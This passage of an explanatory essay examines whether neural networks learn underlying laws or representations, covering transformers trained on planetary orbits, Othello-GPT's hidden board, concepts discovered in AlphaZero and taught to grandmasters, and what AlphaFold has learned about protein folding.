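For the orbits, the equivalent of the marker's position is the system's state, meaning its masses, relative positions and relative velocities. Vafa and colleagues created 100 small tasks in which the correct answer was a weighted sum of these quantities, and fine-tuned a separate copy of the transformer on each. They compared the copies with an "oracle", a learner that receives the state directly. The fine-tuned copies often gave similar answers for very different states and different answers for very similar ones.

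The researchers also fine-tuned the model to predict forces. For the planets of our solar system, they gave it the true force at 1% of the time steps, and it predicted the rest poorly. They then fine-tuned it on the strength of the force in thousands of simulated systems and used PySR to search for a formula that fitted its predictions in each of five samples.

| Sample | Formula for the force, up to a constant factor |
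|---|---|
| 1 | (sin(1/sin(r − 0.24)) + 1.45) / (1/r + m₂) |
| 2 | cos(cos(2.19 · m₁)) |
| 3 | cos(sin(0.48/m₁)) |
| 4 | sin(r + 8569.2 + 1/m₁) |
| 5 | cos(cos(exp(m₂))) |

Here m₁ is the planet's mass and m₂ the star's. None of the formulas resembles Newton's law, and three omit the distance. Vafa and colleagues conclude that the transformer behaves as if it constructs a different law for each sample.

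That goes further than the evidence. All five samples came from one test set and one fine-tuned network, and the network computes a single function from inputs to outputs. If a short formula described that function well, the search should have found roughly the same one each time. The five unrelated formulas suggest that no short formula fits, and that the search fitted chance features of each sample.

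The oracle in this experiment predicts each new case from the forces in the two training examples with the most similar states. It contains no law of gravity, yet PySR recovered Newton's formula from its predictions in all five samples. Researchers can therefore recover a law from a system that only looks up similar cases, as long as the system compares them by the right quantities. The transformer's failure shows that it did not group cases by their Newtonian state after fine-tuning, which isn't quite the same as showing that it lacked the law.

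### Whether the law was missing or the test missed it

In *From Observation to Insight*, Posner, Lei and Schölkopf (2026) take the result as evidence that the transformer never learned the mechanism. They conclude that researchers must encourage explanatory structure during training. That the transformer never learned the mechanism is the simplest reading, but a network can fail such a test for other reasons.

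Vafa and colleagues gave a small version of the force task to three 2025 language models: OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Each model received a planet's path and ten true values of the force, and had to fill in the rest without being told that the values were forces. Most of the predictions were poor. But these models can state Newton's law when asked, so failing to apply a law to a new task does not prove that a network has no trace of it.

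The task was also harder than it looks because the force depends on the planet's mass, which barely affects the planet's own path. This is also why small moons were hard to weigh. Vafa and colleagues partly made up for this by including two time steps from each test system in the fine-tuning data. They also trained a transformer on pairs of bodies with similar masses, both of which move noticeably. This time PySR returned m₁/exp(r), which is still wrong, although it does increase with one of the masses and decrease with distance.

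Internò, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026) made a more direct challenge in *The Observer Effect in World Models*. They argue that the transformer had encoded the physics and that fine-tuning destroyed it by changing the network's weights. They repeated the orbit experiment with the weights unchanged, and trained a weighted sum of the activations to predict the force.

On 50 test sets with conditions outside the training range, the readings had a correlation of 0.91 with the true forces, compared with 0.05 for the fully fine-tuned network. A weighted sum of the raw positions reached only 0.45, so the transformer had done part of the conversion from positions to forces. Internò and colleagues also show that fine-tuning can overstate what a network learned beforehand. In a simulation of supernovae, a network that forecast badly scored well after fine-tuning because it had learned the new task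 from the examples.

They suggest that narrow fine-tuning data may have caused the damage. In the fine-tuning data based on our solar system, the star always has the same mass, whereas the original training data included stars of many masses. Training on a single mass may have made the network lose information about speed and distance. This could explain the poor force predictions in our own solar system, but not the five strange formulas, because Vafa and colleagues obtained those after fine-tuning on stars of many masses. The loss of information also looks small. Among the units that changed most, the best correlation with speed or distance fell by about 0.15, which is hard to reconcile with a fall from 0.91 to 0.05 in the predictions.

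The successful reading also does not show that the transformer *uses* forces to make its forecasts. The typical error was about 25%. The formula that Internò and colleagues extracted was 1/r² plus a leftover term, whereas Newton's law multiplies 1/r² by the masses.

A network that knew nothing about forces could produce a similar result. Before Newton, Johannes Kepler had described planetary motion purely in terms of geometry. Planets move in ellipses with the Sun at one focus, and the line from the Sun to a planet sweeps out equal areas in equal times. The second rule means that r² times the planet's angular speed is constant along an orbit, so

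angular speed = constant / r²

When a planet's distance from the Sun doubles, its angular speed around the Sun and the Sun's pull on it both fall to a quarter. Anyone who can read the planet's angular speed from a network can therefore also read how the force on it changes along its orbit. But a network needs something like angular speed to forecast positions, whether or not it computes forces.

Kepler's laws were also enough to predict the training data. Vafa and colleagues left out the planets' gravitational pull on each other, so every simulated planet follows an exact ellipse.

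### From ellipses to forces

In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) tested directly whether transformers can learn Kepler's account instead of Newton's. They began with the symbols that Vafa and colleagues' transformer used for positions, each of which stands for a bin of coordinate values. Before training, the symbols for neighbouring bins are as unrelated as those for distant ones, so the network has to learn from the data which bins are close together. After training, the best weighted sum of the numbers in a symbol's embedding accounted for only about 86% of the variation in its true coordinate.

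With smaller networks trained on simple waves, they found that the unexplained part of the variation was roughly proportional to

V^1.33 / D^1.15

where V is the number of bins and D the amount of training data. Ten times as many bins would therefore need about 14 times as much data to give an equally good map. Liu and colleagues think that a poor map makes it impossible to recover gravity, because the network cannot calculate distances reliably. This seems too strong, since the same transformer forecast positions very accurately and must have worked out where the planets were in some later layer.

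They solved this by giving the transformer coordinates as ordinary numbers. At first this made long forecasts worse, because small errors built up until the predicted planets fell into the Sun or flew off. Adding random noise to the past positions during training made the network robust to its own errors, and it then outperformed the versions that used symbols.

It still did not learn Newton's account until they changed how many past positions it could see. With only the two most recent positions, it has little choice. If the time step Δt is short, then

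next position ≈ 2 · (current position) − (previous position) + a · Δt²

where a is the acceleration due to gravity. Take a planet on a circular orbit of radius 1 around a star with GM = 1, where M is the star's mass, and let Δt = 0.2. The planet was at (0.980, −0.199) and is now at (1, 0). Continuing in a straight line would take it to (1.020, 0.199). Gravity gives it an acceleration of 1 towards the star, which shifts it by 0.04 to (0.980, 0.199), and this is its true next position to three decimal places. Without an estimate of the force, the network would miss.

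A network given 100 past positions can instead work out the ellipse and continue along it. Liu and colleagues used probes to check which quantities they could read from each network. The figures are the approximate share of variation that the best probe explained.

| Past positions visible | Force | Shape and orientation of the ellipse |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.999 | 0.9 |
| 100 | 0.9 | 0.998 |

The network that saw 100 positions made better forecasts, because a curve fitted to many points is less sensitive to noise than a calculation from only two. Training that rewards only accurate forecasts would therefore favour Kepler's account in this setting. Unlike Ptolemy's account, it is not false, and it is very accurate for a single planet. But it does not describe how strongly two planets attract each other or how a stone falls.

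The 0.9 in the bottom row also bears on the claim that fine-tuning destroyed Newton's law. Internò and colleagues read forces with a correlation of 0.91, which corresponds to about 83% of the variation. Liu and colleagues could read forces at least that well from a network that seems to rely on ellipses. The comparison is loose because the two experiments used different data, but it suggests that the transformer of Vafa and colleagues contained much accurate information about orbits, including forces, without necessarily using Newton's law. Fine-tuning may have hidden some of this information, but nobody has shown that it hid the law.

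Both follow-up studies relied mainly on probes, but interventions could provide better evidence. If the transformer uses forces, changing its activations to encode a stronger pull should bend the forecast orbit by the amount Newton's law requires. IAIFI, an American institute for AI and physics, describes a study that used causal tests as well as correlations to examine transformers trained on oscillators, such as a weight on a spring. The study found that the networks compute the matrix exponential, a standard way to calculate such motion.

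The researchers' knowledge of Newton's law guided all of this work. *Interpretable Machine Learning in Physics* (Wetzel, Ha and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes verifying that a network has learned an expected concept from discovering an unexpected one. Lemos and colleagues knew that forces act between pairs of bodies, and Liu and colleagues chose two past positions because Newton's law requires no more. The symbolic regression came closest to discovery, since nobody gave PySR the inverse-square law, but it worked on a part of the network that its designers had set aside for forces.

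## Othello and chess: a hidden board and concepts new to grandmasters

The team that recovered Newton's law had set aside part of its network for forces. Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) asked in *Emergent World Representations* whether a network would form a representation of its target even if its designers set aside no part for it. They chose the board game Othello, where the target is the current position, which anyone who knows the rules can work out from the moves.

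Othello players take turns placing black or white discs on an 8 × 8 board, which starts with four discs in the centre. A move is legal only if it traps enemy discs in a straight line between the new disc and another disc of the player's colour, and the trapped discs then change colour. For example, if a row contains a black disc, then a white disc, then an empty square, Black can play on the empty square and turn the white disc black. A disc can change colour many times in a game, so a list of moves doesn't directly give the colours on the board.

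Li and colleagues trained a transformer, Othello-GPT, to continue lists of Othello moves. It received each move as one of 60 arbitrary symbols, one for each square outside the centre. Nothing in the input indicated that the symbols stood for squares, that the squares formed a grid or that the discs had colours. The main training set contained 20 million games of random legal moves, so the network had to learn which moves are legal, not which are good. On new games, its top prediction was illegal only 0.01% of the time, compared with 93% before training.

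Memorizing games cannot explain this. Othello has four possible opening moves, and Li and colleagues trained another copy of the network without any games that began with one of them, which removed a quarter of all possible games. The new copy predicted illegal moves only 0.02% of the time in games that began with the missing move.

### Mine and yours

Li and colleagues looked for the board by training probes to predict from the activations whether each square was empty, black or white. A probe that always predicted "empty" would be wrong about 47% of the time. Probes that used a weighted sum of the activations were wrong at least 20% of the time. Probes with a hidden layer of their own reduced the error to 1.7%.

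A probe with a hidden layer might compute the board from information about the moves, in which case its success would show little about Othello-GPT. To test this, Li and colleagues trained the same probes on a network with random weights, which also carries information about the moves. Those probes were wrong at least 25% of the time, so the trained network must have done most of the computation of the board.

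At that point, the network seemed to store the board in a complicated form. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, found a simpler form in the same trained network. They classified each disc by whether it belonged to the player whose turn it was ("mine") or to the opponent ("yours"), instead of by whether it was black or white.

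| Probe | What it reads for each square | Lowest error |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum | black, white or empty | about 20% |
| Small network with a hidden layer | black, white or empty | 1.7% |
| Weighted sum | mine, yours or empty | 0.4% |

The exclusive-or network helps explain why this makes such a difference. A disc is white when either it belongs to the player about to move or Black is about to move, but not both. This is exclusive-or, which no weighted sum can compute. So if the activations record "mine" and "yours", a weighted sum can read those directly, but turning them into colours takes a probe with a hidden layer.

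The size of the original error fits this explanation. A probe that detected every empty square but got disc colours right only by chance would be correct on the 53% of squares that are empty and on half of the rest, or about 76% in total. When Nanda and colleagues repeated the weighted-sum probe for colours, it was right about 75% of the time.

### Changing the board from inside

Both teams also tested whether the network uses this board to predict moves. In the row described earlier, Black can play on the empty square because a white disc lies between that square and a black disc. If the network uses the board, it should stop predicting that move when researchers change the activations so that the probe classifies the white disc as black.

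Li and colleagues made 1,000 edits of this kind, each to a single square. If the edited board allowed, say, eight legal moves, they took the network's top eight predictions and counted both the illegal moves among them and the legal moves that were missing. Judged against the edited board, the network's predictions averaged 2.68 errors without the edit and 0.12 with it. They also edited 1,000 boards into positions that no legal game can reach, and the average fell from 2.59 to 0.06. The network could not have learned these positions from its training games, so it must have been computing the legal moves from the edited board.

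The edits took some care. Changing one layer was unlikely to be enough, because later layers also draw on unedited information from earlier moves and can partly undo the change. Li and colleagues used gradient descent to adjust the activations in several layers until the probe gave the desired reading. Nanda and colleagues could simply add a vector to the activations x,

x′ = x + αd

where d is the direction for "mine", "yours" or "empty" and α sets the strength of the edit. This left an average of 0.10 errors when they changed a disc's owner and 0.02 when they erased a disc.

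Probes can sometimes read a board from a network that does not use it. *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) reports tests on smaller versions of Othello-GPT. A single-layer version predicted legal moves about 95% of the time, and probes could read the board from it about as well as from the first layer of the full network. But editing that board did not change the predicted moves in the expected way, so the board resembled the idle third unit in the exclusive-or network. In a four-layer version, the edits worked much as they did in the full network.

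### One procedure or many local rules

Othello-GPT seems to update the board in a messier way than the single general procedure a programmer would probably write, which checks all eight directions from the new disc and flips any discs that the new one traps.

Nanda and colleagues checked which layer of the network first contained the correct board and which first contained the correct list of legal moves. From about the middle of the game, the moves often appeared in an earlier layer than the board, and this became more common as the game went on. This suggests that the network does not always work out its moves from the complete board. Late in the game, most squares are full and an empty one is more likely to be legal, so a simple rule about the discs around it may be enough. Yet editing the network's internal board still changed the moves correctly in late positions, with an average of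 0.112 errors, so the network seems to have more than one way of reaching the same answer.

In 2024, researchers who tried to reverse-engineer Othello-GPT found that it appeared to calculate the state of the board using many independent rules, each for a small part of the board. A rule might apply only when someone has just played on a particular square and certain neighbouring squares are full. The evidence for a square's owner also rose and fell from layer to layer as different components added to or subtracted from it. The researchers could not rule out that the network also used a single compact algorithm, but their best guess was that it had only the rules.

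*Exploring how OthelloGPT computes its world model*, a bachelor's thesis write-up, considers rules that check whether a given direction contains a certain number of discs due to be flipped, followed by a disc of the other colour. It reports what may be mild evidence against the idea that single units carry such rules. If the rules are spread across units, listing them all will be hard.

A network can play legally with such rules because Othello needs relatively few of them. A rule for flipping discs along one line specifies the square just played, a direction and the number of trapped discs, which gives 960 possible rules on an 8 × 8 board. A network that had learned all of these separately would update every board correctly without containing anything that corresponds to the general procedure. Freeborn's patchwork networks are similar, except that a patchwork in Othello can be exactly right.

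Vafa and colleagues applied their inductive bias probe, the fine-tuning test from the orbit study, to networks trained on Othello. These networks tended to treat different boards alike if the boards allowed the same next moves. In one example, a network fine-tuned to fill in the board got some squares wrong, but its board allowed exactly the same moves as the real one.

For example, suppose it is Black's turn, and a row contains a black disc, two white discs and an empty square, in that order. If the first white disc were black instead, Black could still play on the empty square, because that move would trap the remaining white disc. Unless the changed disc matters for some other line, a network that confuses the two rows will make no mistake on its next move.

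This result and the probes' 99.6% accuracy on individual squares can both be right if the network tracks the board well for predicting moves but does not group positions by their complete boards when it has to learn something new. A board has 64 squares, so even that accuracy leaves about one wrong square for every four boards. Fine-tuning may also have hidden part of what the network had encoded, as in the dispute over orbits.

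Yuan and Søgaard (2025) extended the probing to seven language models, including Mistral, LLaMA-2 and Qwen2.5, which they trained on Othello. They report that the models recover the board layout with up to 99% accuracy and form very similar board features. The hidden board is therefore unlikely to be a quirk of one network. This does not settle the dispute about local rules, because networks could represent the same board but calculate it in different ways.

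Probing Othello-GPT shows that it represents the board, editing that representation shows that the network uses it, and checking it against the rules of the game shows that it is almost always accurate. People can understand the representation immediately because they already know what an Othello board is. It is much less clear how the network calculates it. The case for a hidden hypothesis would be more interesting if the network encoded something about its game that strong players don't know.

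### Human ideas in a self-taught chess network

AlphaZero, a program from DeepMind, plays chess better than any human. Engineers gave it the rules but no human games or advice, and it learned by playing against itself. Its neural network takes a position and outputs a probability for each possible move and an estimate of who will win. The program uses these outputs to search promising sequences of moves before choosing its next move.

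In *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2022) looked for familiar chess concepts in AlphaZero's network. They defined a concept as a function that assigns a number to each position, such as 1 if the player has both bishops and 0 otherwise. They wrote 116 concepts of their own and took others from Stockfish 8, a conventional chess program whose scoring formula includes terms such as threats and the value of the pieces. For each concept, they trained weighted-sum probes on up to 100,000 positions, at every layer of the network and at many stages of its training.

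Many of the concepts were at least partly readable. Most were barely readable until about step 32,000 of the million training steps. After that, the probes' accuracy rose rapidly with depth through the first half of the network and then levelled off. None of these concepts came from human examples, so some human ideas about chess seem to be useful to a very different kind of player. McGrath and colleagues note that their method shows correlation, not causation, so AlphaZero may not use the concepts.

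The probe for Stockfish's overall score made some of its largest errors in 12 positions where it rated White's chances higher than Stockfish did. White could capture Black's queen in all 12. The probe's ratings were probably higher because AlphaZero's activations already reflected the coming capture, while Stockfish's formula scored the position as it stood.

As AlphaZero grew stronger, a few concepts, such as Stockfish's measure of threats, became easier to read from its network and then harder again. In *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025) found a similar change across the layers of a 270-million-parameter transformer that plays at grandmaster level. Probes for concepts such as control of the centre reached up to 85% accuracy in early layers but only 50% to 65% in deeper ones. Lomasov and colleagues describe this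 as a drift towards "alien representations". But the deeper layers, which must produce a move, might simply no longer keep those concepts in a form that a probe can read, so the drop in accuracy does not show that better concepts have replaced the human ones.

### Searching for a concept without a name

Researchers can use a probe to find only what they already know how to label. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (2025), Schut, Tomašev and colleagues tried to find concepts that human players lack. They assumed that a concept corresponds to a direction in the activations, as "mine" does in Othello-GPT, and looked for directions that distinguish AlphaZero's plans from weaker ones.

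1. They took two versions of AlphaZero, one slightly stronger than the other, and collected positions from its games where the two preferred different moves. Whatever explained the difference was probably something AlphaZero had learned late.
2. For each position, they compared the sequence of moves that AlphaZero's search preferred with sequences that it had considered and rated lower.
3. They searched for a vector v that scores the preferred sequence higher at every step. If z⁺ holds the activations for the preferred sequence at a given step and z⁻ those for a weaker one, the condition is v · z⁺ ≥ v · z⁻. For plans that work by avoiding something, they reversed the inequality.
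4. Among the vectors that meet these conditions, they chose the one whose entries have the smallest total size, ignoring signs. This tends to set most entries to zero.

For example, suppose three units have activations (3, 2, 1) and then (4, 1, 2) in the preferred sequence, and (1, 1, 2) and then (2, 2, 1) in the weaker one. The differences are (2, 1, −1) and (2, −1, 1), so only the first unit is higher in the preferred sequence at both steps. We require v to score the preferred sequence higher by at least 1 at each step, because otherwise a vector of zeros would do. The smallest solution is (0.5, 0, 0), which ignores the other two units.

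In a real layer with 16,384 units, a search is likely to find some vector that separates a few sequences, even if that vector is meaningless in every other position. Schut and colleagues needed to filter out such vectors, as well as vectors for ideas people already know.

One filter tested whether a concept could be taught. For each vector, the researchers found other positions where it favoured AlphaZero's preferred sequence. The student was an earlier version of AlphaZero that chose the same move as the finished version in fewer than 20% of those positions. The researchers trained it to imitate the finished version on some of the positions and tested it on the rest. A concept passed if the student improved more than it did after training on random positions from AlphaZero's games. This filter removed 97.6% of the candidates.

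Students trained on a concept's examples also improved more on random positions than students trained on random positions did. This suggests that the selected examples were useful for training in general, not just for teaching that concept.

The other filter tested novelty. Schut and colleagues ran 17,184 positions through AlphaZero's network and found that those from its own games varied in more independent directions than those from grandmaster games, 8,269 compared with 7,857 in one late layer. They then compared how accurately they could rebuild each concept vector from the main directions in AlphaZero's games and from the same number of directions in human games. Suppose the human positions vary only in the first two coordinates and AlphaZero's only in the first and third. The human directions can then reproduce only the 0.6 in the concept vector (0.6, 0, 0.8), while AlphaZero's can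 reproduce the whole vector, so the concept would count as novel. The filter removed 27.1% of the remaining candidates, so fewer than 2 in 100 passed both filters.

The novelty score measures what people know only indirectly. It depends on how AlphaZero's network represents positions from human games, and grandmasters may know ideas that rarely come up in their games. Schut and colleagues also accept that novelty is partly a matter of judgement, because a new concept may combine familiar ones.

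One of the puzzles shows such a combination. The grandmaster wanted to develop a bishop to a natural square near the centre. AlphaZero moved it further along the same diagonal, which provoked Black to attack it with a pawn, and then brought it back to the square the grandmaster had chosen. The pawn's advance weakened the shelter around Black's king, so a few moves later White could give up the queen for a knight and a bishop and still have the better position. The same sacrifice would have lost if the pawn had not moved. Chess players know about provoking weaknesses and sacrificing queens, but the grandmaster missed this way of combining them.

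### Four grandmasters and 13 concepts

Schut and colleagues tested 13 of the concepts on four grandmasters, all current or former holders of world championship titles. Each player studied three or four concepts, and no two players had the same set. In phase 1, the players tried to solve about four puzzles per concept. In phase 2, they saw the same puzzles with AlphaZero's preferred sequences of moves. In phase 3, they tried new puzzles for the same concepts. The researchers divided the puzzles between phases 1 and 3 at random and counted an answer as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

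| Grandmaster | Solved in phase 1 | Solved in phase 3 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

All four improved. Together they solved 13 of 52 puzzles (25%) before the lesson and 24 of 51 (47%) after it. Scores rose for eight concepts, stayed the same for three and fell for two.

Schut and colleagues report an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept, with a standard error of 0.12, and call it statistically significant. That standard error looks too small. There were eight gains, three ties and two losses, adding up to 11 extra puzzles, so the standard error across the 13 concepts must be at least about 0.32. The gain may still be real, but the evidence for it is much weaker than reported. If the lessons had no effect and each change was equally likely to be up or down, a split at least as uneven as eight to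 two would occur about 11% of the time. Schut and colleagues describe the study as a proof of concept and say that statistical conclusions would require a larger one.

The paper does not describe a control group, so the gains have several possible explanations. The phase 3 puzzles may have happened to be easier. The player with the lowest first score gained the most and the one with the highest gained the least, as we would expect if luck had affected the first scores. A low scorer also has more room to improve, though.

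The players may also have learned something more general than the concepts. After seeing a dozen of AlphaZero's solutions, a grandmaster knows that the answer is often a quiet or strange-looking move and can search accordingly. Schut and colleagues accept that this may explain part of the gain, but argue that the effect should be smaller than for weaker players because players at this level look for unusual ideas anyway. This is reasonable, but in the first phase, when the players searched as they usually do, they missed three quarters of AlphaZero's moves. A control group that studied AlphaZero's solutions to unrelated positions would show how much improvement comes from getting used to its style.

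The grandmasters' comments are better evidence that they understood the individual plans. They called some ideas "something new" and "not natural", and one player explained in detail how a quiet queen move prepared a pawn sacrifice several moves later. But the comments don't show that the players understood what the plans had in common, and the players never saw labels showing which puzzles belonged to the same concept. Schut and colleagues admit that even they may not know exactly what unites the examples. They linked one concept to familiar ones, such as gaining space and recapturing pieces, but these only partly describe it.

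AlphaZero also may not use each vector as a concept when it chooses moves. The student networks learned from examples selected using the vector, which shows that the vector picks out useful positions but not that it caused AlphaZero's choices. Researchers could test this by weakening the vector's direction in AlphaZero's activations and checking whether it stops choosing the plan, just as the Othello teams changed discs on the hidden board.

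A similar test could show whether the grandmasters learned a concept or only learned to find better moves. Researchers could show them new positions and ask them to pick out those where the concept applies, before they look for a move. If they picked the same positions that researchers identified using AlphaZero's vector for the concept, and players who had studied other concepts chose differently, that would be good evidence that the grandmasters had learned the concept itself.

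## Protein structure: what AlphaFold has learned about folding

Researchers can check what they find in a game-playing network against the known rules of Othello or chess, but they have no comparable set of rules for proteins. A protein is a chain of amino acids, of 20 standard kinds, that quickly folds into a three-dimensional shape. This shape largely determines what the protein does. Measuring a protein's shape in the laboratory can take months or years. In 2020, the Protein Data Bank, a public archive, held about 170,000 structures, a tiny fraction of the number of proteins with known sequences.

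According to a hypothesis known as Anfinsen's dogma, a protein chain settles into the shape with the lowest free energy. Predicting structures from physics this way requires an accurate formula for the energy and a method for searching an astronomical number of possible shapes. AlphaFold 2, which DeepMind published in 2021, predicts most structures very well although its designers gave it neither.

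### From sequence to structure

Jumper, Evans and colleagues (2021), in *Highly accurate protein structure prediction with AlphaFold*, describe a process with four main parts.

1. **Search.** The program looks through databases for related proteins, mostly from other organisms, and lines up their sequences so that corresponding positions share a column. It can also take in known structures of related proteins, called templates.
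2. **Trunk.** A series of 48 similar blocks updates two tables. One holds the aligned sequences. The other, the *pair representation*, has an entry for every pair of positions in the chain and comes to encode how they are related in space. Each table influences the other in every block.
3. **Structure module.** This part treats each amino acid as a separate rigid piece. All the pieces start at the same point, and the module moves and turns them into place. It may break the chain along the way, which lets it adjust every part at once.
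4. **Recycling.** The outputs go back into the network as inputs, and the whole process repeats a few times.

The related sequences are useful because positions that touch tend to evolve together. Suppose a positively charged amino acid at position 12 touches a negatively charged one at position 47. If a mutation makes position 12 negative, the two repel each other and the protein may no longer fold. A second mutation that makes position 47 positive can repair the damage. Across many species, biologists will then find either charge at each position, but seldom the same charge at both. Well before AlphaFold, statistical methods used this *co-evolution* to predict which positions touch.

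AlphaFold 2 entered CASP14, a 2020 blind test on protein structures that researchers had solved but not yet released. Its median backbone error was 0.96 ångströms, compared with 2.8 for the runner-up. A carbon atom is about 1.4 ångströms wide. Jumper and colleagues also tested it on 3,144 protein chains that entered the Protein Data Bank after its training data ended and had no close match in that data, and the median error was 1.46 ångströms.

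AlphaFold's designers built in a good deal of knowledge. They assumed that related proteins have similar structures, and they fixed the internal geometry of each piece of backbone. They also arranged the updates to the pair representation in triangles, so that the network updates each pair of positions using third positions. This reflects a constraint on distances. If A is 5 ångströms from B, and B is 6 from C, then A cannot be more than 11 from C. But the designers did not specify which statistics the network should calculate from the aligned sequences, and they included no rule for hydrogen bonds, the weak attractions that hold much of a protein together. The network places these bonds well anyway. A hidden hypothesis would have to be among the things the designers left open.

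To follow the calculation, Jumper and colleagues froze the network and trained a separate structure module for each block, which gave them 192 intermediate structures per protein. For one bacterial protein, the right shape appeared within the first few blocks. For ORF8, a protein from the virus that causes COVID-19, the network kept rearranging the pieces almost until the end. These structures are stages of a calculation, although in sequence they look like a protein folding. AlphaFold learned from finished structures, so its calculation need not follow the route that a real chain takes.

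### Energy, evolution or memory

There are three main accounts of what AlphaFold has learned. It may have learned an approximate energy function, which scores how well a sequence suits a shape. It may mostly use co-evolution to work out which amino acids are in contact, then assemble a structure that fits those contacts. Or it may recognise patterns in a sequence and recall structures from its training data. *Proteins with alternative folds reveal blind spots in AlphaFold-based protein structure prediction* (2025), a review, argues that AlphaFold relies on sophisticated pattern recognition rather than combining co-evolution with a learned energy function. All three accounts could be partly right.

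AlphaFold's accuracy drops substantially when it has fewer than about 30 related sequences, and having more than about 100 improves it only slightly. Jumper and colleagues suggest that AlphaFold needs these sequences to find roughly the right shape, but not to refine it.

Roney and Ovchinnikov (2022), in *State-of-the-Art Estimation of Protein Model Accuracy Using AlphaFold*, proposed that AlphaFold has learned an energy function but needs related sequences to guide its search through the huge space of possible shapes. If so, it should be able to assess a candidate structure without them.

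Roney and Ovchinnikov used 133 proteins with known structures and thousands of candidate structures for each, some nearly right and others badly wrong. They gave AlphaFold the protein's sequence and one candidate as a template, but no related sequences. To prevent AlphaFold from simply matching the protein's sequence to the template's, they blanked out the template's sequence and most of its side chains, which distinguish one amino acid from another. They scored each candidate by multiplying AlphaFold's two confidence estimates by the similarity between the candidate and the structure AlphaFold produced. The similarity factor lowers the score when AlphaFold's confidence is high only because it has moved away from the candidate.

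| Method | Average rank correlation with true quality |
|---|---|
| AlphaFold, without related sequences | 0.925 |
| DeepAccNet, a network built to judge structures | 0.831 |
| Rosetta, a hand-designed energy function | 0.760 |

A correlation of 1 would mean that a method ranked all the candidates correctly. Without templates or related proteins to work from, AlphaFold's predictions for these proteins were poor. Their average TM-score, a measure of structural similarity, was 0.408, where 1 is a perfect match and 0.5 is a common threshold for having the same overall fold. So AlphaFold could identify good structures that it could not find itself.

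Memorization might explain some of this, if the training data included the same proteins. But Roney and Ovchinnikov repeated the test with candidate structures for CASP14 proteins, whose actual structures were not public when AlphaFold was trained, and AlphaFold beat every ranking method that had entered the competition. It could not have memorized those exact structures, though its training data may have included similar ones.

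A good score is also not necessarily a physical energy. Roney and Ovchinnikov use "energy" for any function that is best near the true structure and generally tracks how likely the sequence is to take a given shape, rather than for literal free energy. In CASP14, for example, AlphaFold correctly placed the side chains around the metal in a zinc-binding protein, although its calculation included no zinc. In the real protein, the zinc helps hold those side chains together. A network that had learned what structures in the archive usually look like would place them correctly, but one that calculated the energy of the chain alone might not.

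### Co-evolution without an alignment

Researchers can use protein language models to study what a network can learn from sequences alone. ESM-2 was trained to predict hidden amino acids in protein sequences, without any structural data. ESMFold adds a folding trunk similar to AlphaFold's and predicts structures from a single sequence, without an alignment of related sequences. The lack of co-evolutionary information in its input might suggest that it relies on physics.

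*Protein language models learn evolutionary statistics of interacting sequence motifs* (2024) gives another explanation, concluding that ESM-2 stores statistics about short patterns of amino acids that interact. A network can do without an alignment because its weights already contain much of the same information. The paper's method, the categorical Jacobian, measures how changing the amino acid at one position affects what ESM-2 predicts at every other position. For a chain of 100 amino acids, with 20 possibilities at each position, this gives 2,000 × 2,000, or 4 million, numbers. If changing position 12 strongly affects the prediction for position 47, the model has probably learned that the two positions evolve together. The method requires no further training on contacts or structures, so it tests what ESM-2 learned from sequences.

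Fold switchers, proteins that can take two quite different shapes, are a harder test of both the energy and co-evolution explanations. A good energy function should rate both shapes highly. But according to *Fold-switching proteins*, a 2025 review, AlphaFold and similar models often miss the second shape even when the aligned sequences contain clear co-evolutionary signals for it.

Chakravarty, Schafer and colleagues (2024), in *AlphaFold predictions of fold-switched conformations are driven by structure memorization*, combined more than 280,000 predictions from several versions of AlphaFold 2 and 3. The success rate was only 35%, even for fold switchers that were probably in the training data. They concluded that some of the successes came from memory rather than learned energetics. Schafer and Porter (2024), in *AlphaFold2’s training set powers its predictions of fold-switched conformations*,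 tested CFold, a version of the AlphaFold 2 network trained on fewer structures, on eight fold switchers whose alternative shapes AlphaFold 2 had predicted. They attributed AlphaFold 2's success with such shapes to its training set.

These results are good evidence that AlphaFold sometimes recalls structures. They are weaker evidence against it having learned an energy function, because a network could score the second shape well and still fail to find it. Fold switchers are also unusual, so AlphaFold's behavior on them may not be typical.

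### Mutations that ought to change the answer

A more general approach is to change a sequence so drastically that the structure should change too. Feldman, Brogi and Skolnick (2026) did this to 200 proteins in *Adversarial Sequence Mutations in AlphaFold and ESMFold Reveal Nonphysical Structural Invariance*, using AlphaFold 3, the 2024 successor to AlphaFold 2. They chose mutations to do as much damage as possible, for instance replacing small, water-avoiding amino acids with large, water-attracting ones. Even with 40% of the chain altered, AlphaFold 3 on average still predicted the same fold for single-chain proteins as it had for the original sequence. At 20%, its average confidence was still above the usual threshold for a reliable prediction.

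Feldman and colleagues also mutated 15 fold switchers at sites where experiments had shown that mutations trigger the switch. AlphaFold 3 still mostly predicted the original fold. This is stronger evidence of a mistake than the main experiment, which compared the model's predictions with each other and not with measured structures of the mutants.

One study suggests that AlphaFold may rely heavily on memorised templates, because its confidence correlates with the quality of the best template in the training set. But proteins with no similar sequence in the training set kept their folds just as well as the others, which would be surprising if the model were recalling close relatives.

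The aligned sequences may explain this better. A chain with 40% of its positions altered still matches the original at the other 60%, so a database search will probably return many of the same relatives, which still indicate the original fold. ESMFold, which doesn't use an alignment, changed its predictions after far fewer alterations. For one protein with 40% of its positions altered, the similarity to the original prediction was 0.753 for AlphaFold 3 and 0.293 for ESMFold. Feldman and colleagues suggest that the two models' different training objectives may be responsible. Running AlphaFold 3 on the mutants without any related sequences would help separate these explanations.

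The training data may also play a part. AlphaFold learns to produce structures like those in the archive, which consists of structures that researchers managed to determine. The archive contains few examples of chains that fail to fold, so the model had little opportunity to learn what makes folding fail.

### Trying to expel a ligand

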